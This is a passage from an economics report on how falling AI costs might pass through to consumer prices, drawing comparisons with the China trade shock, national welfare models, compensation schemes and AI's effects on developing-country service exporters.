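The right-hand column is more realistic because it uses the evidence on how prices responded. But it depends on estimates that each use half the data and are less reliable than the overall result.

Bai and Stumpner found no significant difference between five income groups or between four regions of the country. This doesn't contradict Jaravel and Sager, because they compared whole categories, such as beer and wine, while Bai and Stumpner compared what rich and poor households paid within a category, such as for cheap and expensive beers.

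The same price cut helps poorer households more, relative to their incomes, if they spend a larger share of income on the products. In 2015, the purchases in the barcode data came to 27 percent of income for the poorest fifth of households and 6 percent for the richest fifth. A price fall of 2.1 percent would have been worth about 0.6 percent of income to the poorest group and 0.1 percent to the richest. These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since the poorest fifth includes students and retired people who live partly on savings. Still, poorer households probably gained at least as much from lower prices, relative to their incomes, as richer ones.

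### How fast AI is getting cheaper

To measure the price of AI, economists have to hold its quality constant, as statisticians do with televisions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so a set of answers that cost $100 would have cost $10 to $20 a year later.

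Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range. In one example, a model released in April 2025 needed 43 million tokens of output to solve 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. It now considers those figures less suitable because they did not account for the longer answers that newer models write, which can make an answer cost more even when the price per token is lower.

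The trend looks very different for a customer who always buys the best model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares token prices for cheap, mid-range and top models. The table shows these prices beside the test costs that Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

| What the customer buys | Change in price per year |
|---|---|
| The same test score, from whichever model is cheapest | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
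| Tokens from a cheap model | 47% cheaper |
| Tokens from a mid-range model | 36% cheaper |
| Tokens from a top model | No clear trend |
| A full test run on the newest top model | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

Top models have become more expensive to run because they are larger and produce longer reasoning. A firm that needs the same routine work every year saves a great deal, but its AI bill may rise if it keeps moving to harder work.

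*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that several token price indexes fell sharply in the months before October 2026, though no single index covers all use.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. AI has therefore become cheaper mainly because the same task takes less computing, whereas many American manufacturers cut their prices in the 2000s by accepting lower markups. Competition may have mattered more in the AI price war of 2026, after these data end.

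Prices may also be falling more slowly for real work than for tests. Developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that these models do especially well on tests but tend to be less reliable elsewhere.

### From cheap AI to cheap services

Households buy some AI directly. In June 2026 Google cut the price of its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). That saves a subscriber $36 a year. Any larger savings will have to come from lower prices for other goods and services produced with AI.

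Those prices can't fall nearly as fast as the price of AI. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to check a contract, and $400 of that pays for junior lawyers. If AI does half of their work for $20, the firm saves $180, or 18 percent of the fee. If the price of AI then falls from $20 to $2, the firm saves only another $18. Once AI costs little compared with the rest of the bill, clients gain mainly when AI takes over more of the work or when competition forces the firm to charge less for the remaining work.

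History gives some reason to expect that clients will eventually benefit. In industries with unusually strong productivity growth, producer prices have tended to rise more slowly than elsewhere, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026). The finance professor Jeremy Siegel also expects AI to sharpen competition, because AI agents will shop around and negotiate on their owners' behalf (Pringle, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*, 2026). If he is right, AI could lower markups even in industries that hardly use it, much as Chinese competition lowered them in American manufacturing. But sellers can use AI too, and it could help them work out how much each buyer will pay.

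The rating firm Egan-Jones expects AI to put pressure on the hourly fees of auditors, consultants and lawyers, but EconoTimes' *Egan-Jones Says AI Could Squeeze Hourly Professional Services Fees* (2026) notes that the firm offers no estimates or timetable. Siegel's claim is also a forecast, and the St. Louis Fed's evidence comes from productivity growth in general. None of the three measures how a law firm's fees changed after it began using AI.

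For now, households are more likely to notice prices that AI has pushed up. CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* (2026) reports that analysts blame AI investment for more expensive smartphones and other gadgets. Neely's *AI was sold as a deflation machine* (2026) repeats the writer Derek Thompson's complaint that AI has so far raised prices, although its promoters promised it would lower them. Neely thinks the costs come first. That may be true, but an early rise in prices isn't evidence that they will later fall.

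### What households spend their money on

Chinese factories made things that households buy directly. In 2015, the average American household spent 26.6 percent of its income on tradable goods, including food, clothing, cars and petrol. Households buy most office work indirectly, as part of other products. For example, insurance premiums pay for claims staff, and hospital bills pay for people who code and dispute bills.

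How much AI lowers a household's cost of living depends heavily on whether firms pass on their savings. Suppose a household spends 2 percent of its money directly on office work, such as tax advice, and office work makes up 15 percent of the cost of everything else it buys. If AI halves the cost of all this work and firms pass on all the savings, the household's cost of living falls by about 8 percent. If firms pass on nothing and only the tax adviser gets cheaper, it falls by 1 percent. The household can't choose a hospital by the efficiency of its billing department, the way it could choose cheaper Chinese shoes by the price on the shelf.

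Housing accounts for roughly 30 percent of consumer spending, and AI can do little to reduce its largest costs. It might speed up design and planning applications, but it doesn't create land in popular cities, and people still have to do most of the building. If AI raised incomes, households might bid up rents and house prices, and landowners would collect part of the gain.

Caring for children and elderly people takes human labor that AI can't yet replace. If wages rise elsewhere, care providers usually have to pay more to keep their staff, so care becomes more expensive relative to everything else. But care could become cheaper if displaced workers moved into care work and pushed down pay, as Autor fears. Parents would then save money at the expense of care workers.

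Poorer households might gain less from cheap office work than they did from cheap goods, because they buy less legal, financial and tax advice. But AI can also give people services they could never afford before. Someone who would not have hired a lawyer can use a $4.99 subscription to understand an eviction notice. The consumer price index won't record this gain, since the person never paid the old price. It resembles the gain from extra variety that Amiti and colleagues counted for Chinese goods, and it would be just as hard to value.

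### Data that would show pass-through

To measure pass-through, economists need to know how much a firm's costs and prices each fell. If AI saves the law firm $180 on a contract and the client's bill drops by $90, pass-through is 50 percent. Economists can't calculate this from profit margins alone, such as the flat ones Slok reported.

The price also has to be for a finished piece of work. Suppose a lawyer used to charge $500 an hour for a job that took ten hours, and with AI charges $600 an hour and finishes it in six. The hourly rate has risen by 20 percent, but the client's bill has fallen by 28 percent, from $5,000 to $3,600. An index of hourly rates would rise even though the client paid less. Records of what clients paid for standard jobs, such as a simple will, a small company's tax return or a translated page, would avoid this problem if they also tracked the quality of the work.

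With such records, economists could compare services by how much of their work AI does, as Jaravel and Sager compared products by China's market share. They would still need to rule out other causes of price changes, which is harder for AI than it was for Chinese imports. The release of a model that can do a task no earlier model could do would be a better test than a sudden cut in AI prices, because AI is often too small a part of a firm's costs for a cut to affect what the firm charges. If the price of that task fell soon after the release, while the prices of similar tasks that AI still couldn't do stayed the same, that would be good evidence that buyers were getting some of the savings.

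## Whether national gains outweighed the losses

In four prominent models of the whole economy, the China shock made the United States better off on average, but by no more than about 0.2 percent. Economists build such models because the country's net gain from Chinese imports isn't simply shoppers' savings minus lost wages. Some of the savings came out of American manufacturers' profits, and some displaced workers found other jobs.

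### Four models of the American economy

Each team fits its model to data on trade and jobs, then reruns it without China's growth after 2000. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the China shock. The teams express the national gain as a percentage of what people consume over their lifetimes.

*Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) accounts for the difficulty of changing jobs. A furniture maker in North Carolina might earn more at a Texas hospital but would have to change both industry and state, so people leave declining industries slowly. In the paper's model, China's growth between 2000 and 2007 removed about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs, or 16 percent of the decline in those years. Builders and service businesses bought cheaper materials and hired more people, and national welfare rose by 0.2 percent. Real wages fell at first in 47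 percent of the model's labour markets (each is one industry in one state), but only about 4 percent lost in the long run.

In their model, Caliendo and colleagues assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. They also assume that workers foresaw the whole course of China's growth, which makes adjustment easier than it really was.

In *Globalization, Trade Imbalances, and Labor Market Adjustment*, Dix-Carneiro, Pessoa and colleagues model an economy in which households can borrow and save. If trade has to balance, Americans pay for extra imports by exporting more, which creates some factory jobs immediately. If they can borrow from abroad, those jobs come later, when the country repays its debts. With borrowing, the China shock explains 28 percent of the decline in American manufacturing between 2000 and 2014, 1.65 times as much as with balanced trade.

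Employers' reluctance to cut pay reduces the gain much more. *Trade with Nominal Rigidities* (Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez 2026) uses a model in which factory wages can fall by only about 1 percent a year. When Chinese competition requires a larger cut, some workers are unemployed until wages have fallen far enough. This limit lowers the national gain from 0.31 percent to 0.12 percent. Twenty states lose, and 18 of them would have gained if wages had been flexible.

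These figures are based on the assumption that the shock ended in 2007. If it lasted until 2011, the national gain roughly disappears. The later date is probably more realistic because Chinese competition kept intensifying until about 2010. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues report that the later date also better fits the slow recovery of exposed places. The agreement among the four models therefore makes the US gain look more certain than it is.

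*Currency Pegs, Trade Deficits and Unemployment* (Kim, de la Barrera and Fukui, 2026) includes China's exchange rate policy in a model of the China shock. China fixed its currency against the dollar until 2005 and then let it rise only gradually. Without this policy, the currency would have risen as Chinese factories became more productive, and their goods would have cost Americans more. In the model, the China shock had eliminated 793,000 American manufacturing jobs by 2012, and the exchange rate policy accounted for 59 percent of those losses.

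Yet the United States gains slightly more with the fixed rate (0.161 percent) than without it (0.148 percent), because cheaper imports outweigh the extra unemployment. This result depends on the assumption that all Americans pool their income, so someone who loses a job can still consume as much as everyone else. In effect, Kim and colleagues calculate what the country would have gained if the winners had fully compensated the losers.

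| | What the model adds | National gain | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliendo and colleagues | The cost of changing industry or state | 0.2% | About 4% of labour markets in the long run |
| Dix-Carneiro and colleagues | Borrowing and saving | 0.18% | No results by region |
| Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues | Wages that are slow to fall | 0.12% | 20 states |
| Kim and colleagues | China's exchange rate policy | 0.16% | No individual losers, because people pool their income |

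None of the four allows for the possibility that losing factories slows later growth. If manufacturers get better with experience, a country that imports goods instead of making them gives up some future improvement. jzmazlish describes a study of globalisation between 1964 and 2014 that tested for such losses and found none in the United States. But in most of those years China was not yet competing with America's more advanced industries.

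### Why the gain is so small

In simple trade models, the gain depends on just two numbers:

new real income / old real income = (new domestic share / old domestic share)^(−1/θ)

The domestic share is the part of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign products when relative prices change. With a single industry that uses only labour, Caliendo and colleagues' welfare measure reduces to this formula plus a term for the cost of moving.

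Suppose the domestic share falls from 1.00 to 0.97 and θ is 5. Real income is then multiplied by 0.97^(−1/5), or 1.006, a gain of about 0.6 percent. The gain is small because buyers who switch easily will move 3 percent of their spending to save only a little. If θ were 2, they would need a larger saving to switch, and the same shift would imply a gain of 1.5 percent. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' model, the national gain falls from 0.24 percent to 0.12 percent when the measure of how easily buyers switch is raised from 4 to 6.

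American imports from China grew by about $300 billion between 1991 and 2007, an increase equal to about 2 percent of US GDP in 2007. If all these goods had replaced American ones, the formula with a θ of 5 would give a gain of 0.4 percent. The actual gain was probably smaller, because some replaced imports from other countries.

A gain of 0.2 percent was worth about $170 a year to the average household in 2007, far less than the $1,500 that Jaravel and Sager estimated households saved through lower prices. Much of that $1,500 came from American manufacturers cutting their markups, but Caliendo and colleagues assume perfect competition, so firms in their model have no markups to cut. Their estimate also subtracts workers' losses, while the $1,500 counts only what households saved on purchases.

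### How many people lived in places that lost

A small average gain can leave many people worse off if the effects vary widely between places. In the model by Caliendo and colleagues, the standard deviation of the effects across labour markets is only 0.09 percentage points. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's estimated effects on income per person vary about 15 times as much across commuting zones, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points. Autor combined this wider variation with several possible values for the national gain to see how many places would have lost overall.

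| Assumed national gain | Commuting zones that lost | Share of the US population living there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25%, based on Jaravel and Sager's price estimates | 82 | 7% |

These are counts of places, so they don't show how individual people fared. A nurse in a losing zone may have kept her job and paid less for clothes, while a machinist in a winning zone may have been out of work for years. Some critics believe local losses were smaller than Autor and his co-authors estimated. If so, fewer places lost. House prices fell in exposed areas, which would have helped tenants, but local public services also declined.

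Of the four models, the one in which wages fall slowly gives the smallest national gain, and it deserves the most weight on this question. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues report that its predicted effects vary across places about as much as Autor and his co-authors' estimates do, whereas earlier models show too little variation.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Charles Hulten, an economist, proved a similar rule for new technology in 1978. When a technology makes some of a country's work cheaper, the gain in national productivity is roughly

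share of the economy affected × percentage cost saving

If AI cuts costs by a fifth in work that makes up 5 percent of the economy, productivity rises by about 1 percent. As with imports, the gain is small when the affected share of the economy is small, even if the technology is impressive.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth 4.6 percent of the American economy and cut their cost by about 14 percent. He multiplied the two to get a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. But his estimate of the savings came from experiments with early systems, which could do far less than those of 2026.

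The same rule gives a much larger answer with different inputs. Anthropic used it in November 2025 in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a study of 100,000 conversations with its model. The company estimated that AI of that generation could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, or almost 20 percent in total. Labour productivity is not quite the measure Acemoglu used, but this explains little of the difference. Anthropic assumed that AI would spread across the economy and that it cut the time for a typical task by about 80 percent. Claude itself estimated these time savings, without counting the time people spend checking its work.

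Hulten's rule is an approximation that works for small changes. For large changes, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when people can more easily use the cheaper work in place of other things. The table compares the rule with exact calculations for three elasticities, assuming AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 20 percent of the economy.

| | Costs fall by 10% | Costs fall by 90% |
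|---|---|---|
| Hulten's rule | 2% | 18% |
| Exact gain, elasticity 0.5 | 2.1% | 34% |
| Exact gain, elasticity 1 | 2.1% | 58% |
| Exact gain, elasticity 2 | 2.2% | 180% |

The substitution elasticity hardly affects the gain from the smaller cost cut, but it changes the gain from the larger one fivefold, and the rule underestimates the larger cut's gain in every case. The trade formula has a similar weakness. It is reliable for large changes only if θ stays constant as spending shifts, and economists have mostly estimated θ from changes much smaller than the arrival of a producer that could do half of a country's work.

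Both formulas also assume that displaced workers find other jobs. If AI lowers what office workers can earn and employers are slow to cut pay, unemployment could offset much of a modest gain, as in the model by Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues. Central banks could prevent some of that unemployment. In the model by Kim and colleagues, the China shock raises unemployment by 1.77 percentage points when the Federal Reserve responds only to inflation, but by 0.17 points when it keeps total spending growing steadily. The national gain is 0.16 percent under the first policy and 0.21 percent under the second.

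### Whether the winners paid the losers

A net gain of 0.2 percent was worth nearly $20 billion a year to Americans in 2007, so the winners could have compensated the losers. But Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers displaced by imports, paid out only $600 million that year, or about $2 per American.

Most of the extra $58 per resident in government transfers to exposed places came from programmes unrelated to trade. Nearly half of the $58 was medical and retirement benefits, according to the 2013 figures that Autor reproduces. If two-thirds of residents are of working age, the transfers replaced about 16 percent of households' lost wages. The payments went to anyone who qualified, so only part of the money reached people who had lost work.

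Some of the help also discouraged people from finding another job. Federal disability insurance paid people only if they did little or no work. When Caliendo and colleagues added it to their model, manufacturing lost 50,000 more jobs and more people stayed out of work in the long run.

Wage insurance, by contrast, pays people only after they find a new job. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a small version for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 a year would get $5,000 a year.

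In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who were just old enough to qualify for this programme when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The government recovered the cost through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment payments. This is good evidence that wage insurance helps older workers who lose their jobs, but it doesn't show how a national programme for all ages would perform.

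In the model by Kim and colleagues, a temporary American tariff of about 15 percent on Chinese goods would have prevented nearly all of the extra unemployment. But it would have raised national welfare by only 0.017 percent, because shoppers would have paid more.

### Compensation for losses from AI

Congress could extend wage insurance to people who lose work for any reason, so that nobody would have to prove AI was responsible. But this extension would not help young people who can't find a first job, because wage insurance is based on a previous wage.

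Autor favours universal basic capital, which would give everyone part-ownership of companies. The government could open an investment account for each child at birth, and the money would grow until adulthood. Gardels reports that Autor sees this as a hedge. Most people depend almost entirely on what they earn from their skills, and AI could make those skills less valuable. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, their shares would gain value as their pay fell.

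He prefers this to a universal basic income, which would pay everyone a regular sum, because he thinks taxpayers would not keep funding what they saw as other people's leisure. He also argues that democracies listen to people they regard as economic contributors, and that everyone would count as a contributor if they owned capital. The political difference may be smaller than he suggests, since taxpayers would also have to fund the accounts, though only once per child instead of every year.

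The accounts would also have to be very large to replace a wage. A deposit of $1,000 that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. At that return, a person would need $660,000 to receive $33,000 a year, the average pay in the manufacturing jobs that Chinese competition displaced. Accounts opened at birth would not help a 45-year-old who loses a job in 2027.

The hedge also works better for people who own shares before investors expect AI to raise profits. Those who buy later pay a price that already includes the expected profits, so they gain only if AI raises profits more than investors expected. But for a country that imports its AI, a fund that buys foreign shares has an advantage over a tax, because citizens could receive part of an American AI company's profits even if their own government had no power to tax those profits.

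## How shares of world output changed

China produced 1.5 percent of the world's output in 1978 and 15 percent in 2018, according to *World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim's Remarks at the International Forum* (Kim, 2018). The rest of the world's share had to shrink, but that doesn't mean other countries became poorer. Suppose a world economy of $100 trillion includes $30 trillion from the United States and $2 trillion from China. If China's output grows to $20 trillion and no other country's changes, the American share falls from 30 percent to about 25 percent, although Americans produce as much as before. They may even be richer, because China has more to sell them.

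### Measuring China's effect on the United States

Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, estimated how China's growth affected both America's share of world GDP and its living standards. They used trade, GDP and population figures for 75 countries from 1960 to 2020. Over that period China became more productive and also became easier to trade with, and either change alone would have raised its exports. To separate the two, the economists assume that each country makes its own distinct good and sells it abroad at

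price = trade cost × wage / productivity

A trade cost of 2 means a firm has to ship two units for one to arrive. It covers tariffs, transport and anything else that makes selling abroad harder than selling at home.

Huang and colleagues first estimate each country's sales strength, which is how well its goods sell across all markets. If Americans buy less from China than its sales strength predicts, the economists attribute the shortfall to trade costs:

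trade cost^(−θ) = (US spending on Chinese goods / US spending on American goods) ÷ (Chinese sales strength / American sales strength)

θ is again the trade elasticity, which they set at 4. Suppose the two countries have equal sales strength, and Americans spend 4 cents on Chinese goods for every dollar they spend on American goods. The trade cost is then about 2.2. If Americans later spend 8 cents and neither country's sales strength has changed, the trade cost has fallen to about 1.9. The method can't distinguish a lower trade cost from a new American taste for Chinese goods.

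Once the economists know trade costs, they can work out a country's productivity from its income. A country that pays high wages and still sells a lot despite its trade costs must be productive. The economists then run the model, changing only China's productivity and holding everything else at its 2020 level.

In the paper's charts, the American share of world GDP falls by no more than about 6 percentage points as a result, and American welfare rises by less than 0.2 percent. Most of the fall in share occurs because total world GDP is larger. The rest comes from buyers around the world switching from American goods to Chinese ones.

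Japan's productivity briefly overtook America's in the early 1990s and then fell behind again. In the model, America's share of world GDP shrank while Japan was catching up, but American welfare rose. When Japan fell behind, America's share recovered and American welfare declined slightly.

A country's real income depends far more on its own productivity than on its partners' growth. In the model, a 1 percent rise in American productivity raises American real income by about 1 percent. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, Americans gain as much in about five weeks as they gained from China's productivity growth over 60 years. Foreign growth has so little effect because Americans spend most of their money on American goods and services.

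Huang and colleagues also find that changes in American productivity alone can account for America's share of world GDP back to the late 1980s. This result is weaker than it sounds because they measure productivity relative to the average of the 75 countries, so American productivity appears to decline whenever the others catch up. For the same reason, their estimate of China's effect covers only the growth that exceeded the average.

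The model also leaves out trade in parts, which would probably make the gains larger, and services that can't be traded, which would make them smaller. It represents all Americans as one average person, so it can't show who lost. But its small national gain is consistent with the results of the four much more detailed models of the American economy.

### Cheaper imports and tougher competition

China's growth helps other countries by making their imports cheaper, but it can also hurt them by drawing customers away from their exporters. Suppose a small country spends 10 percent of its money on Chinese goods. If those goods become 20 percent cheaper, the country's cost of living falls by 2 percent. But its foreign customers also start buying from China, and its wages have to fall before those customers return.

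If wages fall by 3 percent, the country's own goods also become 3 percent cheaper, which lowers the cost of living by another 1.5 percent, and real income rises by about 0.5 percent. If wages fall by 5 percent, real income falls by about 0.5 percent. A large country that spends 90 percent of its money at home is better protected, because most of what it buys also becomes cheaper. A 5 percent wage cut would by itself reduce its real income by only 0.5 percent.

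A richer China also buys more from abroad, which supports wages in the countries that sell to it. The net effect on a country's wages therefore depends on whether it mainly sells to China or competes with it.

### Gains inside China

No importing country had gains comparable to China's. Between 1978 and 2018, income per person in China rose 25-fold from about $300. Over roughly four decades, close to 800 million people there escaped extreme poverty, nearly three-quarters of the global reduction, according to the World Bank's *Lifting 800 Million People Out of Poverty* (2022).

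China now accounts for about 17 percent of world GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Economy*, but it is still much poorer than the United States. Its GDP per person in 2025 was less than a sixth of America's, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The World Bank reports that 15.2 percent of China's population lived on less than $8.30 a day in 2024.

It is harder to say how much of this China owes to trade. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) compares the world economy with one in which China does not trade. It estimates that trade raised China's real income by only 3.72 percent, which is tiny compared with a 25-fold increase. But the calculation keeps Chinese productivity the same with and without trade, so it excludes anything that Chinese factories learned from foreign customers, investors and competitors.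 If exports were essential to China's rise, this learning must have been the main reason.

### Winners and losers elsewhere

The same comparison gives the gains and losses of China's trading partners and competitors.

| | Effect of China's trade on real income |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | +0.80% |
| Kazakhstan | +0.78% |
| Taiwan | +0.63% |
| Average outside China | +0.13% |
| El Salvador | −0.21% |
| Honduras | −0.27% |

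Nine of the 75 countries lost. Di Giovanni and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper that many of the losers produced textiles and clothing. These countries had been selling to the foreign customers that China won.

However, countries that made similar goods didn't always lose. *The Global Labor Market Impact of Emerging Giants* (Levchenko and Zhang, 2013) studied the combined effect of trade with China, India and the formerly communist countries of Europe. Sri Lanka, a large clothing exporter, gained 2.28 percent, more than any other country outside that group, while Honduras lost 0.37 percent. Six of the ten countries that gained most were in Asia, close to the new suppliers and customers.

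The differences within countries were much larger. If workers and machines can't move between industries, the model implies that real wages and returns to capital change by −5 to +5 percent, depending on the industry. Textile and clothing workers lose the most.

Other estimates of the national effects are also small. Hsieh and Ossa's *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* finds that China's productivity growth from 1995 to 2007 raised or lowered other countries' real incomes by no more than 0.2 percent. Zylkin attributes 1.2 percent of the rest of the world's growth between 1993 and 2007 to trade with China, but 8.8 percent of its growth between 2008 and 2011. The second figure is probably larger partly because other sources added so little growth after the financial crisis.

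Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang model trade in manufactured goods and leave out mining, so their estimates omit most of what exporters of iron ore, copper and crude oil gained when Chinese demand raised commodity prices. Kazakhstan, an oil producer on China's border, probably gained more than the estimated 0.78 percent.

Di Giovanni and colleagues also tested Samuelson's warning that a country can lose when its trading partner learns to make what that country sells. They compared two scenarios for China's future growth, both with the same average productivity gain. When every Chinese industry improved equally, other countries gained an average of 0.01 percent. When China's weakest industries caught up fastest, other countries gained an average of 0.42 percent, and the United States was among those that did better.

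Samuelson's example had only two countries, but with many countries the effects depend more on whether China becomes similar to the average supplier. Many countries could already make clothes efficiently, so cheaper Chinese clothes added little. A new supplier of computers and office machines added more because few countries could make them well. Most countries should likewise gain more from AI that does scarce expert work than from AI that does work many people can already do cheaply, though countries that export the expert work could still lose.

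### Who earns the income from AI

Factories in China paid wages to local workers, even when foreigners owned the factories, and those workers paid taxes and bought imports. AI is not paid wages, so the income from it goes to the owners of models, chips and data centres, and to the comparatively few people they employ. A small number of countries and companies build the most advanced systems, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

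The owners of AI companies will also spend or invest their income, so other countries can still gain by selling to them. But a country that sells food or clothing may gain less from a few thousand rich shareholders than it did from hundreds of millions of Chinese workers whose incomes were rising.

In countries that buy AI, GDP may become a poor guide to what residents earn. Suppose an outsourcing company in one of these countries bills foreign clients $100 million a year, pays its staff $80 million and leaves $20 million for its owners. The staff and owners all live in the country. The company then replaces half its staff with AI that costs $30 million, charges clients the same and keeps the remaining $10 million of saved wages as extra profit. The displaced staff don't find other work. The table shows what the company and its AI supplier then add to the economy.

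| | GDP | National income |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | $100 million |
| AI supplied from abroad over the internet | $70 million | $70 million |
| AI supplied from a foreign-owned data centre inside the country | $100 million | $75 million |
| AI supplied by a company that residents own | $100 million | $100 million |

In the second row, the country imports the AI, so statisticians subtract the $30 million from GDP. GDP and national income fall together, as in the imported-input model. In the third row, the data centre produces inside the country, so GDP doesn't fall. The data centre pays $5 million to local staff and electricity suppliers, and the other $25 million is profit that belongs to foreigners. The country keeps more if it taxes that profit. Ireland already has a similar gap between GDP and national income because foreign companies report large profits there.

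A fall in export prices may also not show up in real GDP. If a call centre handles a million calls a year for $5 each, and competition from AI forces it to charge $4, real GDP doesn't change because the centre still handles a million calls. But the country can buy a fifth fewer imports with the revenue. A country that sells office work and hosts foreign data centres could therefore report healthy growth while its residents' purchasing power falls.

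### The path from cheap labour to wealth

China, like Japan, South Korea and Taiwan before it, grew rich partly by exporting goods made with cheap labour. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) argues that AI could prevent countries that are still poor from doing the same.

A garment worker who earns $3 a day can draw work away from one who earns $150, even with the added cost of shipping. Workers and supervisors learn skills on the job that they later take to better companies, and profits from simple goods pay for the move to more complicated ones. South Korea, for example, moved from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s.

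Kenya and Rwanda hoped to skip manufacturing and sell office services, but AI may now do that work for less than their workers charge. AI could also improve factory machinery, so a new manufacturer would need expensive equipment as well as low wages. If export industries employ fewer people, fewer learn the skills that used to spread from those industries to the rest of the economy.

The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that if robots made everything, poor countries could still sell natural resources, but a government funded by mining fees has little need of its citizens' work or taxes. People would have a strong motive to seize power by force, because whoever controlled the government would collect all the money. Displaced workers in rich countries could at least vote for compensation, but rich countries have rarely made large, lasting payments to poor ones.

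Much of this argument depends on robots that can sew and assemble more cheaply than very low-paid workers. AI Frontiers acknowledges that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effects on manufacturing.

Even before AI, most poor countries lacked the opportunity to grow through manufacturing that AI may now remove. *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World* (Hanney and Kim, 2026) points out that few countries besides Vietnam and Bangladesh have recently come close to repeating East Asia's success. Manufacturing has never exceeded 20 percent of India's GDP, and its share has declined since 2010. In sub-Saharan Africa it is around 10 percent. China has also kept much of the labour-intensive work that poorer countries expected to inherit.

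### Evidence from service exporters

Office services are more immediately at risk, and the two largest exporters among developing countries have fared differently. In the Philippines, outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. Employment in call centres and related services there rose by about 60,000, or 3.7 percent.

The industry has lowered its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. The cut is less alarming than it looks because, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the old target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, far above the recent rate. The new one requires about 4 percent. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad may also be holding back hiring. The employment figures make a sudden collapse in demand unlikely, but they can't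 show how fast the industry would have grown without AI or whether firms have had to lower their prices.

India has more to lose because its IT services industry employed 5.8 million people and exported $200 billion in 2025. *AI冲击亚洲外包产业* (黄 2026) reports that the leading companies added a net total of 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands a year earlier. Tata Consultancy Services cut 12,000 jobs in 2025, the most in its history.

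Hanney and Kim looked for AI's effect on young Indian workers in a national labour survey, using a method called a triple difference. For example, if employment in exposed industries fell by 10 percent among people aged 15 to 24 and rose by 2 percent among those aged 25 to 39, the gap would be 12 points. If the gap in industries that AI hardly affects were 4 points, the estimated effect would be the remaining 8 points. The method removes the effect of anything that hurt all young workers equally, or everyone in an industry equally.

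Employment of entry-level IT workers fell by this measure after ChatGPT's release. This result resembles the American payroll evidence, and both may partly reflect overhiring during the pandemic.

Beginners may be having trouble getting hired outside the United States too. A Thai man told the IMF's magazine Finance & Development (2026) that a senior engineer with AI no longer needs a junior one. This is only one person's account, but it fits the weaker hiring of young workers in the United States.

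The two countries may differ because AI is better at writing code than at calming an angry customer. If so, the Philippines may only have more time before AI has the same effect there. Its firms hope to move into more specialised work such as financial analysis and healthcare administration, but AI is improving at those tasks too.

### Cheaper expertise for poor countries

The World Bank is more optimistic. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones. AI could also make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries substantially more productive, a share nearly as high as in rich countries. Where doctors, teachers and agricultural experts are scarce, even a modest AI tool may be much better than the help people have now.

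The 4.5 percent figure covers only jobs that already exist, so it doesn't address the worry about lost paths to wealth. Kenya hopes to create a million outsourcing jobs over five years, and the figure wouldn't reflect the loss if those jobs never came. An average for all developing countries also hides the risk to India, where IT workers are a tiny part of the population but earn a large share of the country's export income.

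The gains from expertise don't depend on exports in the same way. A nurse who diagnoses more patients correctly makes a poor country better off even if it sells nothing new abroad. The country still has to earn enough foreign currency to pay for the AI, but cheap models and open-weight ones keep that cost low. In Huang and colleagues' results, which also favour this kind of gain, a country's own productivity affects its living standards much more than foreign competition does.

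The disagreement is therefore largely about how poor countries learn. Export factories mattered to East Asia partly because people learned to work productively in them. People might learn some of the same skills directly from AI. The Straits Times describes a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15 percent more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. That is encouraging, but those workers already had jobs, and AI doesn't replace the foreign customers, investment and wages that came with an export job.

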